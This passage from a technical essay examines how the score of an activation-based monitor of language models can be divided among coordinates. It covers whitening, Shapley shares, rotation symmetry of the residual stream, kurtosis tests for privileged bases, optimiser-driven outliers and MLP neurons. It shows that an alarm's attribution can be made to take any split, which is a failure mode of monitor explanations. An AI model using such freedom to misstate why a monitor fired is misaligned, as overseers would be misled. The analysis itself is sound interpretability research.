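Plain ZCA whitening, $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, keeps the whitened vector as close as possible to the original in squared distance. In the example it agrees with corr-max because both coordinates have the same variance. If a change of units multiplies every value of $x_1$ by 10, the corr-max shares stay at 8.89 and 2.22, but the ZCA shares become 4.82 and 6.29, so the other coordinate now has the larger share.

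PCA whitening concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates. It divides the offset along each principal axis by the standard deviation along that axis, so the shares are the terms $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ from the previous section. For the flagged point, the long axis of the ellipse contributes 1.11 and the short axis contributes 10.

Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix, so each whitened coordinate combines one original coordinate with those after it in the list, and the shares depend on the list's order. With $x_1$ first, $x_1$ receives 11.11 and $x_2$ receives 0. With $x_2$ first, $x_1$ receives 4, which measures how unusual it is alone, and $x_2$ receives 7.11, which measures how unusual it is given $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives 7.56 for $x_1$ and 3.56 for $x_2$, which are the Shapley shares with the conditional baseline.

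Factory engineers have long had the same difficulty with Hotelling's $T^2$, a version of the squared Mahalanobis distance that they use to monitor production. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009) note in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* that there is no unique way to split $T^2$ into independent parts, and that principal components do not always have a physical meaning.

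The table collects the divisions of the same alarm. The shares add up to 11.11 in every row, apart from rounding.

| Rule | One share | The other share |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, missing values set to the mean | $x_1$: 11.11 | $x_2$: 0 |
| Shapley, missing values predicted from the rest | $x_1$: 7.56 | $x_2$: 3.56 |
| Corr-max | $x_1$: 8.89 | $x_2$: 2.22 |
| Cholesky, $x_1$ listed first | $x_1$: 11.11 | $x_2$: 0 |
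| Cholesky, $x_2$ listed first | $x_1$: 4.00 | $x_2$: 7.11 |
| Principal axes | long axis: 1.11 | short axis: 10.00 |

The rules can agree much better when the coordinates are fixed and only moderately correlated. Garthwaite and Koch use six measurements each of 100 genuine Swiss 1,000-franc notes and one suspicious note. The suspicious note's squared distance from the genuine ones is 55.69, and no two measurements have a correlation above 0.664. The table compares their corr-max shares with the Shapley shares calculated from their published means, standard deviations and correlations.

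| Measurement | Corr-max share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Height on the left | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| Height on the right | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Lower margin | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| Upper margin | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| Diagonal | 9.9 | 8.3 |

Both rules give the margins the largest shares, but they differ on which margin ranks first. Garthwaite and Koch also try a method from ecology that looks for the variables with the largest coefficients in the principal components of least variance. The component with the least variance is mostly the difference between the left and right heights, the two measurements with the lowest corr-max shares. It accounts for only about 8 of the 55.69, so an analyst who chose it for its low variance, without computing its share for this note, would start with the wrong measurements.

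### Any split of a single alarm

After whitening, an analyst can produce any non-negative split of a single alarm by choosing a rotation. Let $h$ be the whitened deviation, with $|h|^2=d^2$, and let $t_1,\dots,t_p$ be any non-negative numbers that add up to $d^2$. The vector

$$g=(\sqrt{t_1},\sqrt{t_2},\dots,\sqrt{t_p})$$

has the same length as $h$. If $h$ and $g$ differ, set $v=h-g$ and

$$Q=I-\frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

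This matrix is a reflection that swaps $h$ and $g$. It satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$, so $QW$ is another valid whitening. In the new coordinates the flagged vector is $Qh=g$, and its shares are $t_1,\dots,t_p$. An analyst who wants a rotation instead can reverse the sign of one coordinate, which doesn't change that coordinate's square.

For the flagged point, the whitened principal coordinates are 1.05 and 3.16. Turning the whitened axes by about 27 degrees gives each axis 5.56 of the total score of 11.11, and turning them by about 72 degrees gives one axis the whole score. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, one whitening assigns the whole score to coordinate 2,760 and another divides it equally among all the coordinates. Both whitenings describe the same vector exactly and make the normal data uncorrelated with equal variances.

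The argument applies even more directly to a monitor that scores reconstruction error from principal components, because that score is already a squared length and no whitening is necessary.

The proof relies on choosing the rotation after seeing the alarm. An analyst who fixes the whitening beforehand has much less freedom, because the same rotation then applies to every alarm and preserves the angles between them. For example, if two alarms are perpendicular in the whitened space, no rotation can align both with the same coordinate axis. Shares in a fixed basis can therefore show that two alarms differ, even if the basis was chosen arbitrarily.

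### Directions that are not perpendicular

With perpendicular unit axes, the coefficient of a direction $u$ is $u\cdot z$, whatever the other axes are. This is no longer true when the directions are not perpendicular. The table shows the Shapley shares of the score of 5 at the same point, (2, 1), with the first direction fixed at (1, 0) and the second varied.

| Second direction | Coefficient of the first direction | Share of the first direction | Share of the second direction |
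|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 6.67 | −1.67 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 3 | 10.00 | −5.00 |

The first direction's share triples between the second row and the third, although neither the point nor that direction has changed. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $B$, then $z=Bc$ and the coefficients are $c=B^{-1}z$. Row $i$ of $B^{-1}$ is perpendicular to every direction except direction $i$. Each coefficient therefore depends on all the other directions, so replacing one direction can change the shares of the rest.

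An analyst could instead use $(u\cdot z)(u\cdot\Sigma^{-1}z)$ for every direction. Each share would then depend only on its own direction, but the shares would no longer add up to the score. For the directions in the second row, the shares would be 6.67 and 2.5, which add up to 9.17 rather than the score of 5. An explanation that uses overlapping directions, as learned dictionaries do, cannot have both properties.

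### What stays the same

The total score does not depend on the axes, and neither does the deviation $x-\mu$ when it is treated as an arrow rather than a list of numbers. For two deviations $z_a$ and $z_b$, the quantity $z_a^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_b$ also keeps its value under every invertible linear map, by the same cancellation as in the proof for the distance. Analysts using different coordinates will therefore agree on whether the deviations behind two alarms point in similar directions relative to the normal data.

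Some sums of shares survive as well. Suppose the first $m$ whitened coordinates form a block $h_1$ and the rest a block $h_2$, and someone rotates each block separately. The new vector is $(Q_1h_1,Q_2h_2)$, and

$$|Q_1h_1|^2=h_1^\top Q_1^\top Q_1h_1=|h_1|^2.$$

Rotating the directions within a block after whitening may completely change their individual shares of the score, but the sum of those shares, the block's partial score, stays the same. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) splits the squared distance into two such blocks, one for the leading principal components and one for the remainder. Kamoi and Kobayashi did much the same when they compared the nine directions of greatest variance with the other 503.

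Garthwaite and Koch built this property into a second version of corr-max and tried it on nine body measurements of 100 female and 102 male athletes. They divided the squared distance between the average woman and the average man among the measurements. Two of these, percentage of body fat and the total thickness of skin folds, had a correlation of 0.97. They replaced the two with their standardised sum and difference, which received 24% and 28% of the total. Undoing this rotation in the published figures gives about 52% to body fat and almost nothing to skin folds. The pair receives 52% either way, and the shares of the other measurements do not change. Someone who saw only the shares for the original measurements might conclude that skin folds hardly differ between the sexes, although the women's average was 87.0 and the men's 51.4.

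For Shapley shares, a similar result holds without whitening. The shares of a block add up to $z_B\cdot(\Sigma^{-1}z)_B$, where the subscript picks out the block's entries. If an invertible matrix $A_B$ mixes the coordinates within the block and nothing mixes them with the rest, the first factor is multiplied by $A_B$ and the second by $(A_B^\top)^{-1}$. These cancel in the dot product, so the block's total stays the same. A monitor that reads several layers could therefore report a share for each layer that does not depend on the coordinates within the layers, even if activations in different layers are correlated. Mayrhofer and colleagues use block sums in this way for tabular data. They prove that treating a whole row as one player gives the same share as adding up the shares of its cells.

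Block sums give less detail than most analysts would like, and someone still has to choose the boundaries between blocks. Any rotation that mixes coordinates across a boundary can change the sums.

### Whether a unique attribution settles the matter

If Shapley shares are the only division that satisfies the axioms, an analyst has a good reason to prefer them to most of these alternatives once the coordinates are fixed. The axioms don't help with choosing the coordinates, because they apply only after someone has listed the players, which here are the coordinates themselves.

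Suppose the players in the example are the two principal axes instead of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The covariance matrix is diagonal along these axes, so the Shapley formula gives the principal-axis shares $y_i^2/\lambda_i$, which are 1.11 and 10. These satisfy efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, as 11.11 and 0 do. In any whitened coordinates the covariance matrix is the identity, so the Shapley shares are the squares $h_i^2$. Together with the proof above, this means every non-negative split of a single alarm is the unique Shapley attribution for some list of players.

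The literature on attribution usually treats the list of features as already fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include a finite set of players among the assumptions of the uniqueness theorem. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they organise the field around five choices: the value function, the reference point, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the conservation rule. All five come after the choice of features. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026), which extends the Mahalanobis shares to data made of curves, likewise claims uniqueness only for a given way of assigning worth to groups of coordinates.

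Some authors add an axiom about changes of coordinates, but it covers one feature at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi require that a feature's share should not depend on whether someone records a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) similarly proves that a variable's importance over a whole population stays the same under any invertible transformation of each variable separately. Neither covers a rotation, which replaces the variables with mixtures of them.

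Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the choice of players can change the attributions even when the basis stays fixed. They cut each feature into many small steps and treat every step as a player. As the steps become smaller, the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the score along a straight line from the baseline to the input. This can differ from the ordinary Shapley value. For the cube of $x_1+x_2$ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the ordinary Shapley value gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Each is the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms. They agree for the Mahalanobis distance because the score is quadratic, but both still depend on the basis.

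A stronger defence of naming coordinates is that the variables in many datasets are real things that can go wrong separately. Mayrhofer and colleagues applied Shapley shares to a surveillance video of a beach, with each pixel as a player. When a man walked into view, the pixels along his outline and on his head received the largest shares. There would be no reason to rotate the pixel coordinates first, because each pixel records light from a particular place.

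Statisticians who look for single faulty values in a table rely on the same idea, and they give up rotation invariance to do so. In *Cellwise Outliers*, Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) explain that rotating a table can change every cell, so one wrong number in a row may spread to every column of that row. They prove that any estimate of the data's centre that rotates with the data can be arbitrarily wrong if about one value in $d$ is corrupt in each of the $d$ columns. With 4,096 columns, that is about 0.02% of the values. Methods that resist scattered errors therefore have to depend on the original columns.

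Dividing a score among the dimensions is easy to justify for bank notes, pixels and factory sensors because of how the data were produced. For the coordinates of an activation vector, the justification has to come from the network's architecture or training.

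## Testing whether the residual stream has preferred coordinates

A transformer's architecture gives little reason to explain an alarm in terms of individual residual-stream coordinates, because an engineer can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's outputs. But in most trained models, a few coordinates behave very differently from random directions. An analyst who wants to cite coordinates has to check whether they are special in the monitored model, and whether what makes them special is related to the alarm.

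### Rotating the stream without changing the model

In symbols, a feed-forward block with the nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the stream $x$ into the update

$$F(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

Suppose an engineer rotates the stream by a matrix $Q$, so that $x$ becomes $Qx$, and replaces the two weight matrices with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new block computes

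$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx)=QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)=QF(x).$$

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rotation $Q$ cancels before the nonlinear function acts and is applied again when the block writes its output. Every MLP neuron therefore keeps its original value. Adding the update to the stream gives $Q(x+F(x))$, so the next layer receives the same stream in rotated coordinates.

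Attention also reads and writes through matrices, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that the rotation cancels there too. *ARO* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$ on the right and every matrix that writes to it by $Q$ on the left. The rule also covers the embedding, which turns each token into its first stream vector, and the unembedding, which turns the last stream vector into a score for every possible next token.

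Normalisation layers complicate this slightly. Many current models use RMSNorm, which rescales the stream before each block reads it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

The denominator depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The learned gains $g_i$ depend on the axes, since each multiplies one coordinate. But an engineer can multiply the gains into the matrix that reads the result, set them all to 1, and then rotate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This step is linear, so the engineer can build it into the matrices that write to the stream. If a model had no normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace $Q$.

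The rotational symmetry holds only if the weights are free to change. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) freezes the unembedding, so a rotation inserted between layers affects the model.

Engineers already rotate models to compress them. A few very large activations make it hard to store all the activations with few bits, and a rotation spreads the large values over many coordinates. *PrismQuant* (2026) uses one rotation for the whole stream and absorbs it into the weights, so the running model needs no extra step to apply it. Coordinate 2,760 of the compressed model is therefore a mixture of the original coordinates. A team that labels coordinates in the original model and monitors the compressed one would attach its labels to the wrong directions, even though the two models produce nearly the same text.

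### Why arbitrary coordinates have a kurtosis of 3

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether the coordinates are arbitrary in practice. They started from Tim Dettmers's finding that some residual-stream coordinates of large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is odd if the basis is arbitrary, because a strong feature should then spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size in each, or less than 3% for a stream of 1,280 dimensions.

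Their own model had 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. They ran it on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each and counted the coordinates that ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outlier dimensions.

Since the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For one activation vector whose coordinates have average $m$, it is

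$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i(x_i-m)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i(x_i-m)^2\right)^2}.$$

The sums run over the coordinates of a single vector. Elhage and colleagues then averaged the result over many tokens.

In an arbitrary basis, the kurtosis should be close to 3. A random rotation gives a vector a random direction, which is equivalent to drawing $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to the vector's length, so the coordinates look like a Gaussian sample. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ has an average fourth power of $3s^4$, so $\kappa=3s^4/(s^2)^2=3$. A single large coordinate can raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

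Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 in their model's activations. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

High kurtosis shows that the coordinates differ from random directions, but a kurtosis of 3 does not show that they are arbitrary. The kurtosis would also be 3 if each coordinate stood for a separate concept and the strengths of the concepts happened to follow a Gaussian distribution.

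### Training with built-in rotations

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that causes the preference for the coordinate axes. LayerNorm was an obvious candidate because it treats each coordinate separately. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all coordinates, which works identically in any rotated basis. The model performed as well as before, and the tails of its activation distribution were as heavy or slightly heavier.

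Rounding error was another possible cause of preferred coordinates. When a computer adds a very large number and a very small one, it loses digits of the small one, so a model might do better if it kept features of different sizes in separate coordinates. To test this, the team randomly rotated the trained model's weights. The rotation raised the test loss from about 3.02 by much less than the usual difference between two training runs with different random starting weights.

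Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same fixed rotation when it reads from the stream and reverses it when it writes. The layers all compute in one basis, while the stream carries information between them in another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write has its own rotation, so no two layers work in the same basis. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

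The shared-rotation model still had outliers, but in the basis in which its layers compute, where the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The independent-rotations model had only small tails, mainly in the early layers. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they grow large only when many layers use the same axes. Since all the models performed equally well, a transformer doesn't need special coordinates in the residual stream, and these coordinates appear to be a side effect of training.

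### The optimiser's part

Elhage and colleagues suspected by elimination that the cause was Adam, the usual method for updating a model's weights, but they did not claim to have proved it. Plain gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is, so its path depends on the axes.

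For example, let two weights have the gradient (3, 4) and let the step size be 0.1. SGD changes them by 0.3 and 0.4, while Adam's first step changes each by about 0.1. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0). SGD makes the same move as before, but Adam now changes only the first of the new weights, which is a change of about 0.06 and 0.08 in the old coordinates. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

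In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the same GPT-2 design with several optimisers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which scale each weight's step separately, and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so its kurtosis might have been low only because it had learned less. Results from a transformer with 12 million parameters make this unlikely. That model is small enough to reach the same loss with SGD as with Adam, though SGD takes about 16 times as many steps. Its kurtosis still passes 100 with Adam and stays near 3 with SGD.

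Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by fixed random matrices, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. This removed the outliers without making the model worse. This is good evidence that Adam's axes matter, because OrthoAdam still scales each coordinate separately, as Adam does, and changes only the axes.

Normalisation also contributes to outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reduced outliers in two ways. One was to use SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated basis learned during training. The other was to keep Adam but remove the normalisation layers and add other safeguards for stable training. At 7 billion parameters, the average kurtosis passed 600 in the ordinary model and stayed below 10 in the model without normalisation, with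 about the same loss. Removing only the learned gains from the normalisation layers did not help. They conclude that the extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam-type optimisers.

Newer optimisers do not reliably remove outliers by themselves. Muon replaces each gradient matrix $G=USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the singular values, with $UV^\top$. If a rotation turns $G$ into $QG$, Muon's step becomes $QUV^\top$, so Muon has no preferred axes. But Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found nearly as much kurtosis with Muon as with Adam in a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They still used Adam for the embeddings, as is common with Muon, and ordinary RMSNorm still has a separate gain for each coordinate. The outliers disappeared when they also gave RMSNorm a single scale and inserted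 one learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. A model they then trained this way on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers throughout.

Most of the outliers can also be removed without changing the optimiser or dropping normalisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small learned gate after each normalisation layer, which lets the model rescale its activations directly. *TWEO* adds a penalty on extreme activations to the training loss.

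The table shows the effects of these changes. The measures differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. He and colleagues report a related ratio, calculated from the typical size of each coordinate over many inputs. It equals 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size.

| Source | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
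| Kaul and colleagues | Adam to SGD | Kurtosis | 140 | about 3 |
| Kaul and colleagues | Adam to OrthoAdam, with modified attention | Kurtosis | 1,657 | 3.1 |
| He and colleagues | Adam to SOAP | Kurtosis of coordinate sizes | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Park and colleagues | Adam to Muon | Excess kurtosis | 1,819 | 1,575 |
| Park and colleagues | Adam to Muon, with both other changes | Excess kurtosis | 1,819 | 0.04 |
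| Qiu and colleagues | Gates after normalisation | Largest activation | 2,800 | 430 |
| *TWEO* | Penalty in the loss | Largest activation | over 10,000 | under 20 |

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using the ratio of a vector's largest coordinate to its median one. Muon had the lowest ratio, and Shampoo, which also works in a rotated basis, had the highest. This seems to conflict with the experiments by He and colleagues, in which a close relative of Shampoo reduced outliers. The results may not contradict each other, because the two teams used different architectures and the main comparison in *Beyond Outliers* covers only the input to the model's last linear layer. Both teams found that higher learning rates produce larger outliers.

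Switching optimisers for fine-tuning makes little difference to activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon and Adam for fine-tuning existing models on eight tasks. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were nearly tied. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a model's coordinates are special just by knowing which optimiser was used, and has to measure it.

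### What outlier dimensions do

The optimiser helps explain why the large values lie along coordinate axes, but not why the model has them. Kaul and colleagues suggest that the outlier dimensions carry no meaningful feature of the input, since the same dimensions have extreme values whatever the text. Two later investigations found that these dimensions do have functions, though very general ones.

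Qiu and colleagues found coordinates in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 that have large values on nearly every token. In the largest Qwen3 model, coordinate 1,423 is large on most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first token of a text. They argue that such coordinates control the scale of the others. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so one very large coordinate makes all the rest smaller.

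With 4,095 coordinates of typical size 1 and one of size 100, the division reduces the ordinary coordinates to about 0.54 and the outlier to about 54. But the learned gains for such outliers tend to be tiny. In one of the team's models, the outlier's gain fell as low as 0.004, against about 1 for most coordinates. That gain would reduce the 54 to 0.22. A monitor that reads this vector before normalisation would therefore rank the outlier first, while one that reads it afterwards would rank it below most of the others.

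Normalisation can also add outlier channels. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces new outlier channels in the first layer of several models to the learned gains, and finds that the division adds none. Anyone who reports a top coordinate should say whether the monitor reads activations before or after normalisation.

Experiments support the idea that models use the large values. When Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model with activations capped at 100 or less, training broke down. With a cap of 1,000, training finished with a slightly higher loss. The gates removed most of the need for outliers and slightly lowered the loss. The explanation is not settled. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) lists several other explanations for extreme activations and for the excessive attention that models often give to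 the first token, including a role in regulating gradients during training.

At the last layer, outlier dimensions seem to help models predict common words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran eight models on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all activation values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers at the last layer. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list made at one layer can't be reused at another.

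In Pythia 12B, setting the 36 outlier coordinates to zero lowered the share of correctly predicted next tokens from 43.0% to 34.3%. Setting 36 random coordinates to zero changed that share by no more than 0.1 points. Keeping only the outliers reduced the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 195, and the model chose "the" for nearly a third of the passages. The unembedding tends to have large entries for common tokens in these coordinates. When a rarer word fits better, the other coordinates together can outweigh the outliers.

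Mistral 7B and three other models behaved similarly, but the last three fit this pattern less well. Removing the outliers hardly affected OPT 13B or Gemma 9B. In Stable LM 12B, removing them lowered accuracy by 19 points but reduced the variety of predicted tokens instead of increasing it.

### Outlier dimensions in a list of top contributors

A coordinate that is extreme on most inputs does little to explain why one input set off an alarm. It can still rank first in the explanation, especially if the analyst ignores each coordinate's normal range.

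Suppose an outlier coordinate has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6, and each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On a flagged input, the outlier is 63 and one ordinary coordinate is 3. The outlier comes first if we rank coordinates by size, as it does on every other input. The two tie if we rank by deviation from the mean, since both deviate by 3. The ordinary coordinate ranks higher if we measure that deviation in standard deviations, because it is 6 from its mean and the outlier is only 0.5.

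Subtracting the mean is therefore not enough. If all these coordinates vary independently and follow Gaussian distributions, the outlier still has the largest deviation on about three quarters of harmless inputs. An analyst would see the same coordinate ranked first in most alarms and might mistake it for a common cause. A simple safeguard is to rank the coordinates in the same way for a few hundred harmless inputs and look for any that are high in both rankings.

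The effect of an outlier coordinate's large range also depends on the score. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change the Shapley shares of a full Mahalanobis distance, so a large range gives the outlier no advantage there. It can affect scores that depend on scale, such as those with a ridge term or those based on principal components.

A basis can therefore be statistically special even if people cannot interpret its coordinates. The kurtosis test may give a value in the hundreds because of a few coordinates that regulate scale or favour common words. That value would not justify looking up the texts on which neuron 2,760 is most active if that neuron is one of the thousands of ordinary stream coordinates.

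### Running the kurtosis test

An engineer can run the test on stored activations in a few minutes. Elhage and colleagues did not include the last two steps, which help show which coordinates are special and how.

1. Collect activation vectors for a few thousand ordinary tokens from the exact point at which the monitor reads. Keep the first token of each text separate, because its outliers are often much larger.
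2. Calculate $\kappa$ for each vector, using the formula above, and take the average and the median for each layer. The median guards against a few extreme tokens.
3. Multiply all the vectors by one random rotation and calculate $\kappa$ again. Repeat this with about 20 different rotations. The results should be close to 3. For a single Gaussian vector of 4,096 numbers, the standard error is about 0.08.
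4. Compare the original value with the rotated ones. If it is clearly higher than all of them, the coordinates are special. If it is about the same, the test has found nothing, which does not prove that the coordinates are arbitrary.
5. List the coordinates that are among the largest on most tokens, remove them, and repeat the test on the rest. If the value falls to about 3, the test gives no reason to treat the remaining coordinates as special.
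6. Put all the coordinates back, subtract each one's normal mean, divide by its standard deviation, and repeat the test, treating the rotated vectors in the same way. If a high value now falls to about 3, the coordinates differed mainly in their offset and scale.

The sixth step matters because unequal scales alone can raise the kurtosis. If half the coordinates have variance 1 and the other half have variance 4, and all are Gaussian with mean 0, the kurtosis is 4.1. Kurtosis is also hard to compare between models of different widths, since its highest possible value roughly equals the number of coordinates.

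### Preferred directions that are not coordinates

The kurtosis test checks one set of perpendicular axes at a time. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) describes a test for any list of candidate directions, including lists with more directions than dimensions. For each pair of candidates, the test rotates a "spotlight" direction $b(\theta)$ through the plane that contains them. At each angle $\theta$, it calculates the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine with $b(\theta)$ is at least some threshold, such as 0.9. If the activations cluster around the candidates, this fraction rises each time the spotlight passes one.

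Bird tried the method on small image autoencoders whose nonlinear functions acted along directions Bird had chosen, which mostly differed from the coordinate axes. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the axes. Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so neither of the suspected causes from the transformer experiments could have produced this clustering. The result shows that a nonlinear function can create preferred directions by itself, which is relevant to MLP neurons.

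The method would be hard to apply to a large residual stream, because a stream with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million pairs of axes. A cosine of 0.9 is also unlikely unless an outlier dominates the vector, since it means that a single direction accounts for 81% of the vector's squared length. Bird did not test transformers.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes another kind of preferred direction, the unembedding vector of the token that the model is about to predict. This direction changes from one prediction to the next. Guda splits each activation vector into four perpendicular parts. P is the part along the preferred direction. D is the part along the few directions in which the vectors differ most between prompts once P is removed. S is the part along the next few, and F is everything else, usually more than 99% of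 the dimensions.

To see what each part does, Guda scrambled the parts one at a time in ten instruction-tuned models as the models continued stories. At every step, a fixed random rotation mixed the coefficients within one part, about 70% of the way through the network. Scrambling D changed the first token in 64% of cases, and in 42% the model gave a different kind of response, such as asking for context instead of continuing the story. Scrambling S typically left the text unchanged for about five tokens, and it changed the kind of response in only 9% of cases. Scrambling 12 random directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average.

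These large effects do not show that the predicted token's direction organises the stream. D contains the directions of greatest variance, so scrambling it probably moves the activation vector much farther than scrambling random directions does. A fairer comparison would build the same four parts around another token's direction. Guda suggests such a test for the geometric results and says the random control is not entirely clean. The experiments also cover only one depth, and in GPT-OSS 120B scrambling S changed the first token more often than scrambling D did. Scrambling the strongest directions in F had about the same effect as scrambling S, so Guda regards the parts as divisions of a continuum.

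In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 87 degrees from the space that 12 fixed axes span, and about 89 degrees from any one of them. Being nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance therefore does not set the predicted token's direction apart, though Guda also finds its angle of 84 to 87 degrees striking.

A drawback of this decomposition for explaining alarms is that its directions depend on the predicted token, so the shares for two alarms may refer to different directions. But it avoids arbitrary coordinates. If an engineer rotates the model, the unembedding vector rotates with the stream, so the reading along it stays the same, as it does for a converted linear probe. An MLP neuron's input weights also define a direction that rotates with the stream.

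## Naming MLP neurons

An engineer can rotate the residual stream without changing a model's outputs, but can't do the same to MLP neurons. This makes neurons a better choice than residual stream coordinates for an alarm report. For years, most interpretability researchers rejected using neurons in explanations because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 have reopened the question.

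### What the nonlinearity permits

Let $h=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ be the activations of a block's neurons. To rotate them by a matrix $Q$, the engineer would need input weights that make the block compute $Qh$. Using $QW_{\text{in}}$ doesn't generally work, because $\sigma(QW_{\text{in}}x)$ usually differs from $Q\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, as the earlier example of ReLU in two sets of axes showed. The engineer can still make changes that don't mix neurons, such as renumbering them or, with ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant.

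Llama, Qwen and many other current models use gated neurons, which compute

$$h_j=\text{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and $g_j$ and $u_j$ are learned weights. The first factor acts as a gate on the second. Such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these its two poles. Reversing the signs of $u_j$ and of the neuron's output weights leaves the model unchanged, so it is arbitrary which pole counts as positive. But the poles can respond to quite different inputs, so an alarm report should name the pole as well as the neuron.

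Each neuron also has a fixed effect on the stream. If $d_j$ is the neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the block's update is $\sum_j h_jd_j$. A linear probe with weights $w$ that reads the stream after this block therefore receives

$$w\cdot\sum_j h_jd_j=\sum_j h_j\,(w\cdot d_j),$$

with one term for each neuron. Rotating the stream rotates $w$ and $d_j$ together, so these terms keep their values, unlike the shares of the stream's coordinates. In Mistral 7B, 14,336 neurons write into 4,096 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of neuron activations would produce the same update. The activations that the network actually computed single out one of them. This division covers only one block's direct effect on the score. It leaves out attention, the other blocks, and whatever a neuron does through later layers.

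An analyst can still rotate the recorded activations and divide the alarm among the resulting mixtures, because the proof that any split is possible also applies to neurons. The network never computes those mixtures separately, which is an argument against using them, but the argument is much weaker if the network's concepts are themselves mixtures of neurons.

### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they knew the concepts in advance. The input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ concepts. Each strength is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to recover it:

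$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$. Training minimises the squared error of the recovered strengths, weighted by each concept's importance.

When most concepts are active at once, the network gives the $m$ most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. As concepts become rarer, the network starts to keep more than $m$ of them, in overlapping directions. For three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is three arrows 120 degrees apart, as in the opening section.

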